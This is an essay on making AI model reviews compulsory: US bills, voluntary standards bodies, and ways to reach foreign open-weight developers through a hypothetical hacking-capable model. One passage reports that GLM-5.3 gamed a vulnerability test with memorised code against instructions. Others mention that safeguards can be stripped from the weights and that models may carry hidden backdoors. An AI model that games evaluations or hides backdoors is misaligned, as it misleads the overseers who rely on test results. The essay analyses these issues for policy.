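| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Commission may test | No approval needed, but the Commission can require restriction or withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
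| China's interim measures | Generative AI services for the Chinese public | Regulator tries out the service | Yes, before launch | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending | Annual audit; licensed IVO for the largest | Emergency order | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for breaking an order |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Models defined by the Commerce Department | NSA, before release | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | — |
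| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from developers with high AI revenue or research spending | Registered evaluators | Court order | — |

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They also cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

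Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and the Democrats can't pass a law without Republican votes. They would need at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and two-thirds of both chambers to overturn a veto by President Trump. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects pressure for a law on frontier models but considers its scope and timing uncertain.

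The incoming majority can choose from several stricter proposals. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the government and outside groups to test models continuously under standards that also cover open-source models. Her framework has no legislative text or enforcement mechanism yet, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An older bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models before they reach the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists.

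A compromise is most likely on audits. OpenAI said in September that it supported the parts of the FRONTIER Act that require audits, its first endorsement of a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Compulsory approval before release has much less support from the industry.

### Objections to compulsion

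Opponents of regulation worry that small developers will have to pay for rules designed for large ones. The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses tiers to address the concern about small developers, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* describes oversight that varies with a developer's size. Only developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years have to pay for an audit. A $5 million audit would cost the smallest company in that tier about 1.5% of its average annual AI spending.

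So the cost objection is weak against this bill. It would be stronger against compulsory review before every release, because a two-month delay hurts a start-up with one product more than it hurts Google. But if small developers are exempt, a company that finds a cheap way to train a dangerous model would escape the audits because it spent so little.

Thresholds based on computing power will also become outdated. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth of that in two years, well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. That protects companies from wider regulation as computing gets cheaper, but it also prevents officials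 from covering dangerous models that take less computing power to train. The EU's approach is better because it lets officials designate models by capability.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, replies that the bill avoids fixing technical standards in law. It licenses verifiers, who can change their methods as the models change and must keep up to retain their licences. This is a good answer to the problem of outdated tests, but it doesn't address a threshold that determines whether a verifier is involved at all.

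The fear of political misuse is harder to answer. The Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, would choose the official who licenses the verifiers. A hostile Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order just before a critic's most important launch, and courts could hear only constitutional claims until a final order followed. The bill limits the damage by requiring notice to Congress within three days and barring a second provisional order on the same facts, but a company could still lose its lead in 45 days.

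Officials can already cut off access to a model. In June the Commerce Department did this to Anthropic's customers for two models by sending a letter. One argument for a statute is that it would make such decisions slower, more public and easier to challenge. People who distrust the government with a formal power have at least as much reason to distrust it with an informal one.

Finally, the agencies may be too weak for the job. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) supported the June draft by arguing that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator. Private verifiers can probably hire faster and pay more. However, under the FRONTIER Act the developer chooses its verifier and presumably pays it, which creates the same conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies have. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate. They also warn that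 developers have given evaluators too little information and time.

To discourage leniency, the bill revokes a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But the bill also shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits, even after a catastrophe. This shield may be necessary to attract anyone to the work, since no small firm could insure itself against liability for a pandemic, though it leaves the loss of a licence as the main deterrent.

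There may not be enough verifiers either. The duty to hire one begins a year after the Commerce Department first licenses a firm that can take on a client, so it would never begin if no firm qualified. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, so even on schedule, about 18 months could pass between the president's signature and the first assessment.

### Does a voluntary body bring the law closer?

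Hassabis expects voluntary testing to lead quickly to compulsory testing once the tests have been shown to work. But companies in other industries have often adopted voluntary measures to persuade the public that a law was unnecessary.

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explain in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) how an industry can head off a law with a voluntary scheme. Suppose the law would bring the public a benefit of *B*, a voluntary scheme already brings *v*, and campaigning for the law would take time and money worth *K*. People campaign only if *B* − *v* is greater than *K*, so the industry can avoid the law by providing *v* = *B* − *K*. If the law is worth 100 and *K* is 30, a voluntary scheme worth 70 is enough. After a scandal, when people are angry and easier to organise, *K* might fall to 10, and the industry would have to offer 90.

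This isn't necessarily bad for the public. The law would give people 100, but they would spend 30 to win it, leaving the same 70. Maxwell and his colleagues also found that American industry cut toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which fits the idea that companies do more voluntarily when a law is a serious threat.

The argument assumes that people can tell what the voluntary scheme is worth, but with AI they mostly can't. If a standards body seemed to be worth 70 but was really worth 30, it would still prevent the law, and the public would be 40 worse off than if they had campaigned for the law. The secrecy around the government's own tests makes this mistake likely.

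In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether voluntary schemes weaken demand for law. In their experiments, voters, activists and government officials read about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

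A body with only a few members leaves more risk unaddressed, but that last result implies it is also less likely to persuade people that the problem is solved. SAFA, with three founders, should therefore delay legislation less than the White House accord, which six of the best-known companies signed. The experiments measured opinions about the environment, though, and opinions can change quickly after an accident.

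A voluntary scheme can both delay a law and prepare for it. In 1998 European car makers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 by 2008, but they only reached about 154. The EU then passed a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015, and the industry beat it, with an average of about 120. The promise probably postponed the law by several years, but it also led governments to collect emissions data for every new car, which the law needed.

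Even that success was overstated, because the official figures came from laboratory tests that manufacturers had learned to exploit. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that the gap between laboratory results and real driving grew from about 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2015. Making a test compulsory gives companies a stronger reason to game it, which is a good argument for Hassabis's secret questions.

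Voluntary work by AI companies has already contributed to legislation. California's law made safety frameworks mandatory after some developers had published them voluntarily. Trahan backed a federal bill after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. Legislators could hardly have written these rules as quickly if companies had disclosed nothing.

The White House has moved the other way. It set aside its own public-private body and chose to wait for the labs to agree on standards, which is partly why SAFA is planned. If SAFA opens in early 2027, opponents of a federal law could argue that Congress should give it time to work.

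Public opinion makes a long delay less likely. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed. If that holds, *K* is low and a weak voluntary scheme won't satisfy people for long.

Congress could also remove the temptation to wait by setting in advance the date when review becomes compulsory. A standards body could run voluntary reviews for two years and be required to publish how often its tests missed problems discovered later. Submission would then become compulsory unless Congress voted otherwise. Companies would have a reason to help improve the tests during the voluntary period because they would have to take them later.

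## How rules could reach developers who do not volunteer

Even a strict American review law would give regulators little direct power over a company in Beijing that gives its model away, because the company can publish the weights without opening an office, signing a contract or selling anything in the United States. But governments can put pressure on its customers, the websites that host its files and the companies that supply its chips.

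Suppose a Chinese company publishes Heron, an open-weight model that can break into weakly defended company networks and that no outsider has reviewed. Its 300 billion parameters fill 150 gigabytes at half a byte each, so a single expensive workstation can run it. An American bank wants to use Heron for customer service, a start-up in Texas wants to build a coding product on it, and a student wants to run it at home. A criminal group in a country that ignores American requests wants to use it against hospitals.

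### Review as a condition of sale

A government can bar a model from its market until it passes a review, as Hassabis's body would in its compulsory stage. But Heron's developer has no paying American customers, so it loses nothing by ignoring the rule.

The rule works better if it also binds the businesses that use the model. The European Commission does this in its 2025 guidelines on the AI Act. If a developer excludes Europe from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans counts as the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties. Under an American version, the bank and the start-up would have to show that Heron had passed a review before they deployed it. The bank would probably comply, because regulators already examine it. The start-up could hardly afford a frontier review, but a public reviewer could test Heron once for everyone, because it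 wouldn't need the developer's permission.

The student and the criminals deploy nothing commercially, so a market rule does not cover them. Congress could try to ban the download itself, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution doubts that this would be easy, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. He thinks a ban on models that are freely available online could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. American appeals courts have treated software source code as speech since around 2000, but it is an open question whether a model file of 300 billion numbers deserves the same protection.

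### Duties on hosting sites and cloud providers

Many people download open weights from Hugging Face, an American company. A law could bar sites like it from distributing any model above a capability threshold until a reviewer had approved it, and bar cloud companies from offering such a model as a service until then. This would be easier to enforce than a duty on every user because there are far fewer companies to supervise. It would also cover a lot of ordinary business use. Outlook India reports, for example, that Airbnb said it ran the few Chinese open-source models it used only through approved American providers.

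Files are easy to move, though. Alibaba runs a large hosting site, ModelScope, from China, and people can pass weights directly to each other. Hosts have faced this problem before. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, and the code-sharing site GitHub took down the code. A professor at Johns Hopkins University soon posted a copy for teaching. A host could automatically block exact copies of Heron, but compressing or retraining the model changes the file, and the uploader can also rename it. The student and the criminals would each spend perhaps an afternoon looking for another copy.

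Congress has so far focused more on the chips that cloud companies rent out for training. Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, introduced the Cloud Security Act in June. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) explains that a Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may be able to rent one through an American cloud provider. The bill would help providers flag and report suspicious customers, according to House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). It might have stopped Heron's developer from training the model in an American data centre, but it wouldn't affect a finished model.

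### Procurement bans

Procurement rules are easier to defend legally because a government can decide what it buys without telling anyone else what to use. The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer introduced with Republican Nick LaLota on 1 October 2026, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices. It would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on those models, MeriTalk reports. An earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act of 2025, would have required the government to keep a public list of AI models from adversary countries, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025).

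The FIREWALL Act would leave the bank free to use Heron. The start-up would lose its federal customers, and might drop Heron to avoid maintaining two versions of its product. Two House committee chairmen want to extend the ban to federal contract work and remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Banking counts as critical infrastructure under American policy, so their proposals could apply to the bank too.

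Enforcement depends on knowing which model a product uses. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company. An official buying such a tool sees an American company's product. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the China committee, warns that people can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove. An inspector can find a radio on a tower more easily than a renamed model inside a product.

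A ban based on nationality also gives Heron's developer no reason to accept a review, since passing one wouldn't lift the ban. One argument for such a ban comes from Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, who wrote to the Commerce Department that Chinese models might contain hidden backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances", according to Semafor. He is right that a tester can't prove a model has no backdoor. But a backdoor mainly endangers whoever runs the model, while Heron's hacking ability endangers everybody else. Congress could keep a nationality ban for government devices and use reviews to decide which models businesses may deploy.

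### Sanctions on a named developer

After Kimi K3's launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering a trade blacklist and sanctions for Moonshot, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the American accusations against the company "entirely unfounded".

The blacklist is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it but doesn't forbid Americans to use their products. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its older name, Zhipu. It has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the second of which the House committees say NIST identified as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to that point. If Heron's developer were added to the list, all four users could keep using Heron.

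Treasury sanctions can freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with it. The bank's compliance staff would probably remove Heron the same day, though lawyers might well disagree about whether running a free file counts as dealing with its author. The emergency-powers law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", and in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to block Tornado Cash programs that nobody could alter or control. The Treasury lifted its Tornado Cash sanctions the next year. A copy of Heron on the student's workstation is similarly outside its developer's control.

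Sanctions are more promising as a threat, at least against a company that wants foreign investment. Singh writes in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that Moonshot was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong at a reported valuation of about $50 billion. Investors might pay much less for a company that American banks couldn't do business with.

However, the current proposals would punish copying. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports that Senator Bill Hagerty's BLADE Act targets distillation, and Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a House proposal from Bill Huizenga that does the same. Neither would penalize a developer for publishing Heron untested if it had trained the model without copying another, but a developer that distilled an American model could face sanctions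 even if it tested the result carefully. To encourage review, Washington would have to say that developers can avoid sanctions by submitting to it.

### Export controls on chips

Chip controls restrict developers before they train a model. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers have to rely largely on domestic ones, chiefly Huawei's. In remarks to investors that leaked in July, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, or 8% of them. Transformer puts Huawei's total expected capacity for the year at 750,000 chips, to be shared among all Chinese AI companies. Liang called the shortage "currently basically unsolvable" and expected it to last at least three years.

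Judging by the figures, the controls appear to have hurt at least one leading open-weight developer, although a chief executive explaining to investors why his company is behind has a reason to blame suppliers.

Other developers may have found ways round the chip export controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Officials have also examined whether companies exploited a loophole to send chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). In November, allegations that the Singapore company Megaspeed had helped supply restricted chips to China added to pressure for tighter controls in the year-end defence bill, Lau and colleagues report. Transformer favours the Remote Access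 Security Act, which would stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through American cloud services, and the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to verify their location.

If the controls had held, Heron might have come out a year later. Only this one of the five measures would have affected the criminals, because it would have delayed the model for everyone. It does nothing once training has finished, it slows careful and careless developers equally, and over time it encourages China to make better chips of its own.

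A longer delay would be valuable if American developers used it for testing and repairs. In the worked example of lead time, widening the gap helped far more than lengthening the review. But Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, found that people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down could not say how big it should be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that "get ahead first" can therefore always be a reason to put off regulation. If she is right, chip controls could keep widening the lead without anyone using the extra time for safety.

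### Who could still use Heron

The table assumes that each government applies its rule firmly and that Heron is already public, except in the last row.

| Measure | Bank | Start-up | Student | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review as a condition of sale, binding users too | Stopped until Heron passes | Stopped until Heron passes | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Duties on hosts and clouds | Loses hosted access | Loses hosted access | Slightly delayed | Slightly delayed |
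| China FIREWALL Act | Unaffected | Loses federal customers | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Entity List | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Treasury sanctions | Probably stops | Probably stops | Legally uncertain | Unaffected |
| Chip controls, before training | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed |

None of the measures in the table stops criminals who already have a copy of a model. The House committees cite attacks in South Korea in late September and early October, when someone breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It isn't clear how much the model contributed, or whether the attacker ran it privately. If the requests went through DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could at least have closed the attacker's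 account.

Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* concludes that enforcing a ban on open models is futile and that it is better to prepare for powerful models that lack guardrails. This is largely correct about criminals but too pessimistic about accidents. For accidents, a bank matters more than criminals do because it might connect a badly behaved model to millions of accounts, which measures that reach businesses can prevent.

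### Why a Chinese developer might accept tests

Z.ai has delayed a model for safety without an American law requiring it. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part. Z.ai then published all 320 billion parameters under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

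Even after the delay, the model seems to comply fairly readily with requests to attack. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the published version refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The model may have treated the simulations as legitimate security work. In any case, the House committees estimate that anyone can strip the safeguards from the weights for a few thousand dollars of computing.

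So a Chinese developer may be willing to test a model and wait before releasing it, but unwilling to let the result prevent publication. It has commercial reasons to test and wait. Singh writes that Chinese models have made up at least 30% of business use every week since February on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. An independent review would reassure some of those customers, and would be much more valuable to the developer if it also exempted the model from a procurement ban.

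An American-led body would be harder for China to accept. Beijing has asked for a global body that the United States doesn't lead. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access that Anthropic chose for Mythos, and argued that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control advanced tools for cyber defence. A body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is close to the arrangement Z.ai objected to. Chinese companies have been more willing to make commitments at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance, and these covered adversarial testing of their models.

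Beijing, unlike Washington, has the power to stop Heron before anyone downloads it, but it is unclear whether it wants to. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged people in July to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", and in the same speech warned about how AI was advancing. According to Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026), policy analysts thought that stricter rules on open weights might be close. Officials have reportedly also considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. They may want to protect a commercial advantage more than to prevent misuse, but the restrictions would benefit foreign hospitals either way.

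### Could countries recognise each other's reviews?

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts another country's test so that a company needn't take it twice. The European Union and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories, though each still decides for itself which medicines to approve. They agreed on it in 1998, but it began to work only in 2017, after each side had checked the other's inspectors. About 30 countries, not including China, also recognise one another's security certificates for computer products under an arrangement called Common Criteria. In 2014 they limited most of this recognition to the less demanding levels of assurance.

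Britain and the United States could probably do this for AI models soon. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published one set of results. They also belong to an international network of government testers, which met in Seoul in July to work on shared practices, according to AISI.

Mutual recognition would be harder with China. Its compulsory assessment mostly measures whether a chatbot produces forbidden content, so American officials would learn little from it about a model's hacking ability. The American threshold depends on a classified benchmark that the NSA won't share with Beijing. Each government would also worry that the other had approved a dangerous model to help a favoured domestic company.

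Public tests avoid the secrecy problem. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a browser-hacking test, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. The British and American institutes used the same test on K3. Developers and governments in both countries can therefore already compare results without a treaty.

Test results can overstate a model's ability if the model has already seen the answers. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when told not to. Developers' own reports can also overstate what their models can do. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but that CAISI's tests put it closer to GPT-5, about eight months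 behind the leading American models.

Full recognition between Washington and Beijing therefore looks unlikely for now. They could more easily agree on a method, with each government testing its own developers' models before publication and reporting the results in the same form. Other countries could repeat the tests once the weights were released, so they would catch false reports fairly quickly, and more reliably than inspectors can catch most arms-control violations.

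### Testing after publication

Governments can still find out what Heron does if nobody has reviewed it before release. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published it (CAISI, 2026). It found that the model's general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released the previous December. CAISI's result on hacking broadly agreed with UK AISI's.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a much earlier first assessment, with the Commerce Department publishing the risks within 72 hours of a major Chinese release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). Three days is enough time to run existing hacking tests a few times but not to retrain the model as a determined attacker would, so a reassuring first result should be provisional.

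A quick assessment would be useful to everyone who has a choice. It could help the bank decide whether to use Heron and supply the evidence for a market rule or a procurement list based on danger. The Decoder points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index found a steady gap between the two countries, while CAISI found a widening one. Testing alongside a foreign institute, as with K3, should make CAISI's results easier to believe.

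The most useful thing hospitals can learn from testing is the deadline for repairing their systems. According to the House committees, an unnamed American developer reported in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a comparable level. That developer competes with Z.ai, but the interval fits AISI's earlier estimate of the gap in hacking ability. A hospital that learned in April what Mythos Preview could do therefore had until about September to repair its most exposed systems. If testers then confirmed that Heron could do the same, the hospital would know that the deadline had passed and that it should disconnect any systems it hadn't fixed.
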